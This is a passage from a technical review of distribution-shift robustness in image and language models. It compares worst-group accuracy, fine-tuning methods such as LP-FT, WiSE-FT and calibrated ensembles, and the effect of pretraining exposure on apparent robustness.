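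In the linear example, every model with w above zero relies on the spurious feature z. Under the mild shift, the model that ignores z has the highest error, so a researcher who used that shift to test for reliance on spurious features would rank the only model free of it last. A benchmark with a strong positive relation is therefore a poor test for such reliance, whether or not its models depend on spurious features. A good test needs a new domain in which the spurious feature is misleading enough to raise the error of models that use it.

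In the same example, however, a user whose new domain is only mildly different would be wrong to choose the model that ignores z. For that user, improving ID accuracy is the right strategy until that accuracy is close to its maximum. The positive results on natural shifts are good evidence that many real cases are like this, but they don't show whether a particular hospital or bank faces a mild shift.

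Even when accuracy on a whole test set rises with accuracy on ordinary test images, accuracy on part of that set can fall. Teney and colleagues cite Kaplun and colleagues (2022), who identified a subset of CIFAR-type images on which classifiers did worse the better they did on ordinary test images. If such a subset is small, it hardly affects the average, and its errors may go unnoticed unless someone scores it separately.

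### Averages and the worst group

Subgroup tests measure a model's accuracy on the group where it is lowest, usually under a subpopulation shift, in which groups seen in training become more or less common. In Waterbirds, a standard example, two classes of bird and two kinds of background make four groups, and the usual link between bird and background in the training images doesn't hold in the test images.

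When a group is rare, a large gain for it can cost little on average. In an invented case, 95% of images show the usual background and 5% an unusual one:

| Model | Usual background (%) | Unusual background (%) | Average at 95/5 (%) | Average at 50/50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98 | 60 | 96.1 | 79.0 |
| Robust | 95 | 84 | 94.5 | 89.5 |

The robust model loses 1.6 points of ID accuracy and gains 24 points on the worst group. As with colour and shape on Coloured MNIST, whether this raises overall accuracy depends on how common the unusual case becomes. The robust model has higher overall accuracy once the unusual background makes up more than 3/(3 + 24), or about 11%, of the images. A user who cares about each group for its own sake, for example when one group is patients from a minority, may accept the lower ID accuracy however small the group is.

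Group DRO is designed to make this kind of trade-off. It is also easier to justify than the trade-off on TableShift, where the methods mostly lost accuracy on both familiar and new data. Experiments by Teney and colleagues suggest that the trade-off is real on Waterbirds. The models with the highest worst-group accuracy did not have the highest ID accuracy, whether the researchers fine-tuned a whole network or trained only a linear classifier on frozen features.

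However, much of the benefit may not require a special objective. On the toxic comments, training with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic examples came within a point of Group DRO for the worst group. Unlike Group DRO, balancing the classes this way needs no group labels. On the hospital readmission data, Teney and colleagues compared ordinary training with partial and full balancing of the two classes. Full balancing did best on both ID and OOD data, so there was no trade-off.

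Averages can also hide failures in comparisons between domain generalisation methods. Dong and colleagues published accuracy for each of the seven actions in their human, animal and cartoon clips. The percentages imply how many clips each action has. The next table compares three methods on the 1,088 cartoon clips after training on the human and animal clips.

| Action | Clips | Ordinary training (%) | RNA-Net (%) | MOOSA (%) |
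|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeping | 106 | 65.1 | 56.6 | 55.7 |
| Watching TV | 121 | 68.6 | 43.0 | 47.1 |
| Eating | 163 | 39.3 | 33.7 | 59.5 |
| Drinking | 126 | 11.9 | 25.4 | 3.2 |
| Swimming | 148 | 54.7 | 77.7 | 53.4 |
| Running | 214 | 75.7 | 69.6 | 66.4 |
| Opening a door | 210 | 51.0 | 57.1 | 75.2 |
| **All clips** | **1,088** | **53.4** | **53.6** | **54.8** |

The three methods' averages are within 1.4 points of each other, but the methods fail on different actions. MOOSA has the highest average but by far the lowest accuracy on drinking, where it recognised 4 of 126 clips. Overall, it classified 15 more clips correctly than ordinary training did, because it gained 84 on eating and opening doors and lost 69 on the other five actions. If the methods were ranked by worst-group accuracy, RNA-Net would come first and MOOSA last.

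Dong and colleagues think the models confuse drinking with eating, which looks and sounds similar. MOOSA's results fit that explanation because it did much better on eating and worse on drinking, which would happen if it had become more likely to answer "eating".

Worst-group scores are less certain than averages because they are based on fewer examples. For 15 correct answers out of 126, a 95% interval runs from about 7% to 19%, and for 4 out of 126 from about 1% to 8%. Taking the minimum over many groups also biases the result downward, since the lowest group's score is often low partly by chance. With 16 small groups of equal true accuracy, the lowest measured score would fall well below the true one, and a method that changed nothing could appear to improve that group's score on a second test set.

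## Can pretrained models avoid the trade-off?

The methods covered so far try to learn robustness from the training domains. A model such as CLIP, which learned from captioned images on the web, may already do well on a new domain before anyone trains it for the task. Fine-tuning, which continues training a pretrained model on data for one task, usually raises accuracy on data like the fine-tuning set (here the ID data), but it can lower accuracy on other data, including domains the model already handled well. On standard image benchmarks, fairly simple methods now avoid most of that loss. They help less where the pretrained model was already weak, and much of the robustness they preserve may come from the model having seen the supposedly new domains in pretraining.

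### How fine-tuning distorts good features

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared two common ways of adapting a pretrained image network. Full fine-tuning updates every layer. Linear probing freezes the pretrained layers and trains only a new output layer on their features. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, over six ID test sets and over ten OOD ones.

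| Method | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Full fine-tuning gained 2.2 points of ID accuracy over linear probing and lost 6.9 points of OOD accuracy. (Some ID sets have several OOD sets, so subtracting one column from the other does not give a proper shift gap.)

The new output layer usually starts with random weights, so its first predictions are poor, and the large errors also change the pretrained layers. But these changes affect only the features present in the fine-tuning data. The output layer adapts to the altered features and does not fit the unchanged ones.

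A small invented example shows the effect. Suppose the right answer is x₁ + x₂ and the network predicts v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂). Pretraining has already found perfect features, b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the output weight v only needs to be 1. In the fine-tuning data x₂ is always zero, so b₂ never changes. With squared error and very small training steps, v² − b₁² stays constant, and training stops when vb₁ = 1. The final weights therefore depend on where v started:

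| Starting v | Final v | Final b₁ | Prediction when x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 (right answer: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 0.55 | 1.82 |
| 1 (fitted first) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All three networks fit the fine-tuning data perfectly, but only the last handles x₂ correctly. Stopping early wouldn't help the other two, because their v never reaches 1 during fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues prove a similar result for two-layer linear networks. In their experiments, full fine-tuning reached only 61.3% even when they chose the learning rate and stopping point by OOD accuracy, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

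The last row of the example shows their remedy, LP-FT. It fits the output layer first and then fine-tunes everything, so the pretrained layers receive much smaller updates. Compared with full fine-tuning, it raised average accuracy by 0.6 points ID and 9.6 points OOD. Among the six OOD comparisons outside ImageNet, the largest gain was on DomainNet, where networks trained on sketches had to recognise other kinds of image. Accuracy there rose from 55.5% to 80.7%. On satellite images, however, LP-FT still traded ID accuracy for OOD accuracy, scoring 4.7 points lower than full fine-tuning on ID data and 4.8 points higher on OOD data.

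The mechanism requires good pretrained features and a large shift. On CIFAR-10.1, a close copy of CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning scored 92.3% and linear probing 82.7%. Full fine-tuning can also be more accurate than linear probing OOD when the pretrained features are worse. Real networks follow the linear theory only loosely. In the theory, features outside the directions of the training data don't move at all, but in one animal dataset, full fine-tuning moved the features of OOD images 89% as far as those of ID images. LP-FT moved both less than a tenth as far as full fine-tuning did.

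*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports the opposite ranking. Across six training domains, linear probing had the lowest score for what the paper calls OOD robustness (61%) and full fine-tuning had the highest (73%), so linear probing is not a safe default. Weaker or less relevant pretrained features could explain the disagreement, because linear probing can't improve the features it gets from pretraining.

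### Averaging the weights

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, leave fine-tuning alone and change the model afterwards. A zero-shot model classifies images by matching them to class names, without any training on the task. If θ₀ are its weights and θ₁ the weights after fine-tuning, their method, WiSE-FT, uses

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1.$$

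Setting α = 0 gives the original model, and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. The result is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than either of them. The table shows accuracy in per cent for a large CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet. The OOD column is the average over five other test sets.

| Model | ImageNet | OOD average | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot (α = 0) | 76.6 | 73.4 | −3.2 |
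| Fine-tuned (α = 1) | 86.2 | 68.6 | −17.6 |
| Averaged (α = 0.5) | 86.8 | 76.9 | −9.9 |

The zero-shot model has by far the smallest difference, but the averaged model is more accurate in both columns.

As α rises from 0, both accuracies improve at first. OOD accuracy then peaks and falls, while ImageNet accuracy keeps rising for longer and dips slightly near the end. If accuracy changed linearly between the two models, the halfway point would score 81.4% on ImageNet and 71.0% OOD. The averaged model beats both figures by more than five points. Using the test results to pick the best α for each column adds only 0.3 and 0.5 points. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 for users who know nothing about the new domain.

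Both accuracies can rise because the two models make different mistakes and tend to be more confident where they are right. When only the output layer is fine-tuned, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the scores that the models give each class. Suppose that on a photograph the fine-tuned model scores the right class 3 points above a wrong one, and the zero-shot model scores it 1 point below. The average still puts the right class ahead by 1 point. On a sketch, the zero-shot model might be right by the wider margin, and the average would be right again, although each model got one of the two images wrong. Wortsman and colleagues found that the zero-shot model had wider margins on most of the shifted test sets, while the fine-tuned model had wider margins on ImageNet.

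This argument doesn't apply directly to whole networks, because their outputs aren't linear in their weights. Averaging two networks trained separately from random weights usually produces one that does no better than chance. Averaging works here because fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and seems to stay in a region where every point on the line between the two models has low error. It is still an open question why that region also has low error on shifted data.

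Weight averaging also reduces the damage from a badly chosen learning rate. In one comparison, two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, but their accuracies under shift differed by as much as 8 points.

### Averaging the predictions

A related approach keeps both models and averages their predictions. Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, combined a standard model with a robust one, such as a network trained with CORAL, a linear probe or zero-shot CLIP:

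1. On held-out ID data, divide each model's scores by a constant T, chosen so that its average confidence equals its accuracy.
2. Convert the scores to probabilities and average the two models:

$$p(y \mid x) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{softmax}\big(f_{\text{std}}(x)/T_{\text{std}}\big)_y + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{softmax}\big(f_{\text{rob}}(x)/T_{\text{rob}}\big)_y.$$

Without calibration, an overconfident model can override a better one when their predictions are combined. If the standard model gives 99% to one label and the robust model gives 90% to the other, the combined prediction is the standard model's label. If the standard model's 99% should be 80%, calibration changes the combined prediction to the robust model's label.

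Across eleven natural shifts, the standard models averaged 88.7% accuracy ID and 65.2% OOD, and the robust models averaged 86.8% and 72.3%. Ensembles of the two averaged 90.3% and 74.5%, better than either on both measures. They need no OOD data but require running both models at prediction time.

The gain from ensembling depends on what happens to the spurious features. If a feature is missing from the new domain, the standard model's predictions have low confidence, so the robust model largely determines the ensemble's prediction. If the feature reverses, as the backgrounds do in Waterbirds, the standard model pulls the ensemble toward the wrong label with high confidence. On three datasets with reversed features, the published averages imply an OOD accuracy of about 75% for the ensembles, compared with 61% for the standard models and 83% for the robust ones. The robust model alone is therefore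 the better choice for a user who expects a reversal.

Across all fourteen datasets, the ensemble's OOD accuracy was 72.1% when its weights were chosen by ID accuracy and 74.7% when its models were calibrated and weighted equally. Choosing weights by ID accuracy favors the standard model because it relies on features that help on ID data but fail OOD.

### What performs best in 2025 and 2026

LP-FT, WiSE-FT and calibrated ensembles are now several years old, and newer papers mostly treat LP-FT and WiSE-FT as baselines. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) has one of the fuller recent comparisons. Every model starts from the same medium-sized CLIP network, ViT-B/16, and is fine-tuned on ImageNet. The OOD column averages accuracy on four test sets: renditions such as paintings and sculptures (ImageNet-R), sketches,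 photographs selected because an older network misclassified them (ImageNet-A), and a new collection made like the original (ImageNet-V2).

| Method | ImageNet (%) | OOD average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 59.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3 | 59.1 |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 60.6 |
| CaRot | 83.1 | 63.7 |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7 | 64.4 |
| StarFT | 82.9 | 64.4 |
| L2 penalty on features | 82.8 | 64.5 |
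| SAE-FT | 82.9 | 64.6 |

Ordinary fine-tuning barely lowers average out-of-distribution accuracy because the average combines gains and losses. Accuracy rose by 9.8 points on ImageNet-V2 but fell by 6.4 on renditions and 5.5 on ImageNet-A. WiSE-FT, the L2 penalty and SAE-FT beat both the zero-shot model and ordinary fine-tuning on all five test sets, so they remove the trade-off for this network and these shifts.

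The L2 penalty adds to the ordinary loss the squared distance between an image's features in the fine-tuned network and in the original:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \lambda\,\lVert \varphi_{\text{tuned}}(x) - \varphi_0(x) \rVert^2.$$

SAE-FT, the method Morelli and colleagues propose, is more selective. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each image's features as a combination of a few recognisable concepts, such as "ladder" or "red paint". Fine-tuning can then strengthen or weaken the concepts already active for an image, but a penalty discourages it from activating new ones. This makes the changes easier to inspect, although Morelli and colleagues report only marginal gains in accuracy over the direct penalty.

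Differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points can't show which method is best, because most of the rows come from earlier papers. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) lists WiSE-FT at 82.5% on ImageNet with the same network, and WiSE-FT's results there average about 61.9% on the same four OOD sets. That average is 2.5 points below the figure in the table, a far bigger difference than any among the top four methods. A larger α might explain it, since ImageNet accuracy is higher and OOD accuracy is lower than in the table.

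The most recent result comes from Oh, Kang and Ryu (2026), in *Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models*. When their method alters a training image, such as by rotating it, it adds a description of the alteration to the caption. It also treats all images and captions of the same class as matches. They report 83.3% on ImageNet with ViT-B/16 and an OOD average 0.9 points above the best of eight earlier methods. Those eight don't include StarFT or SAE-FT, so it isn't clear which of the newest methods performs best.

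A smaller network, ViT-B/32, scored 79.4% on ImageNet and 51.4% OOD in their tests with altered images and accurate descriptions. Leaving out the descriptions lowered these scores to 78.6% and 50.7%, and using descriptions of the wrong alteration lowered them to 73.1% and 47.2%. Several older methods lost accuracy as training went on, while theirs kept improving. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) reports 78.98% ID and 52.17% OOD for the same size of network, using a method that constrains the function the network computes. Competing methods reached at most 50.09% OOD.

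How well the constraint works seems to depend on what it applies to. In *Infusing fine-grained visual knowledge to Vision-Language Models* (2025), a study of image retrieval, a penalty on changes to the weights alone slightly lowered performance on the new task and did little to preserve performance elsewhere. Wortsman and colleagues also found that a weight penalty didn't do as well as averaging. A small change in weights can alter the features a lot, which may be why penalties on the features do better.

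### Where the trade-off persists

Even the better methods can lose accuracy on a particular kind of image. In the ViT-B/32 experiments by Oh and colleagues, the full method raised average OOD accuracy from the zero-shot model's 48.7% to 51.4%, but accuracy on renditions fell from 69.3% to 62.4%. A gain of 12.2 points on ImageNet-V2, the test set most like the fine-tuning data, outweighed this loss in the average.

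Specialised images pose a different problem, because there may be little robustness to preserve. Morelli and colleagues tested ViT-B/16 on photographs from wildlife cameras (iWildCam). The scores are macro F1, in per cent:

| Method | Familiar cameras | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 8.7 | 11.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47.2 | 35.6 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 38.6 | 30.8 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.8 | 44.8 | 33.1 |
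| L2 penalty on features | 48.1 | 34.7 |
| StarFT | 50.1 | 37.1 |
| SAE-FT | 49.6 | 38.1 |

The zero-shot model scores no lower at new cameras than at the training cameras, but it is nearly useless. Fine-tuning improves OOD performance here, more than tripling the score at new cameras. Moving WiSE-FT closer to the original model, from α = 0.8 to the usual 0.5, lowered both scores. The L2 penalty, which also keeps the model close to the original, did slightly worse at new cameras than ordinary fine-tuning. SAE-FT has the best score there, but its standard deviation of 1.6 points over three runs is larger than its lead over StarFT. All the fine-tuned models still score at least 7 points lower at new cameras than at the training cameras.

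However, the WiSE-FT rows are not a fair test against ordinary fine-tuning. WiSE-FT with α = 1 is ordinary fine-tuning, so the best α could give a worse result on both scores only if the underlying fine-tuned model was different. Wortsman and colleagues used a larger network and found that α = 0.5 improved scores at new cameras by 6.2 points.

The tumour slides are another case that general pretraining covers badly. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, on the Camelyon17 data. It scored 51.1% before fine-tuning, about the same as random guessing, and 95.3% after. A hospital that averaged the fine-tuned weights with the original ones would be mixing a useful model with one that can't do the task.

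There is much less evidence for language models. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how fine-tuning on narrow data can make a model depend on the style or spurious patterns of those data. Tuned models can also do much worse when a user rewords an instruction. *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (Huang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports that adjusting the direction of each training update improved both ID and OOD results in answering questions about images.

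*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applied WiSE-FT to Gemma-2-2B, a small language model fine-tuned on mathematics. The averaged model was more likely to solve a problem in at least one of several attempts. This shows that averaging weights can help language models. However, the aim was to keep the model's answers varied, which is different from making them accurate on a new domain.

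### Has the model already seen the new domain?

The main objection to all the gains on renditions and sketches is that the models may have seen similar images in pretraining, since the web contains many paintings, cartoons and drawings. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that a model can look robust because the test set resembles part of the pretraining data, even if it is new relative to the fine-tuning data.

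*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tested whether CLIP's accuracy on renditions depends on having renditions in its training data. The study trained classifiers to separate natural photographs from renditions and applied them to 200 million images from LAION. It then trained one CLIP model only on natural images and another on a random sample of the same size, of which an estimated 8% to 14% were renditions. It also removed images of the wrong domain from the test sets. The model trained only on natural images was much less accurate on renditions at every scale tested. The training sets were the same size, so the amount of data can't explain the difference.

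The filter was probably good enough to support this conclusion. The classifiers had a precision of 98% on validation data, so a few renditions probably remained among the natural images. These would have helped the filtered model, so a perfect filter might have shown a larger effect. But the experiment covers only one broad kind of shift, so other CLIP results may depend less on exposure. The correction for training data by Shi and colleagues, discussed earlier, also supports the experiment's conclusion.

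The theory behind LP-FT assumes something close to exposure to the new domain during pretraining. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues suppose that the pretrained features suit both the familiar and the new domain, and they suggest that this can happen when pretraining has covered inputs from both. In that setting, fine-tuning can make a model lose accuracy on a domain it once handled, and a robust method prevents that loss without needing to generalise to anything new.

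Exposure to similar images during pretraining matters when predicting how well a model will do in domains that are rare on the web, such as slides from a new hospital. The wildlife and tumour results are more relevant to those domains, although a low zero-shot score doesn't prove that the images were absent from pretraining, because a model may have been trained on similar images without learning which names go with them. Exposure doesn't undermine the comparisons between fine-tuning methods, which all start from the same pretrained model. It also doesn't matter to a user who needs a model for sketches and can get one trained on millions of them.

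Filtering the pretraining data and retraining is expensive, and outsiders can attempt it only when the data are public, which they are not for many language models. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this makes it hard to judge whether a model learned a given ability in pretraining or needs fine-tuning for it. Tabular models pretrained on synthetic tables largely avoid the problem, since their pretraining data include no data from real hospitals or schools. For other models, results on a new test set are better evidence of robustness if its developers can show that the pretraining data contained nothing similar.
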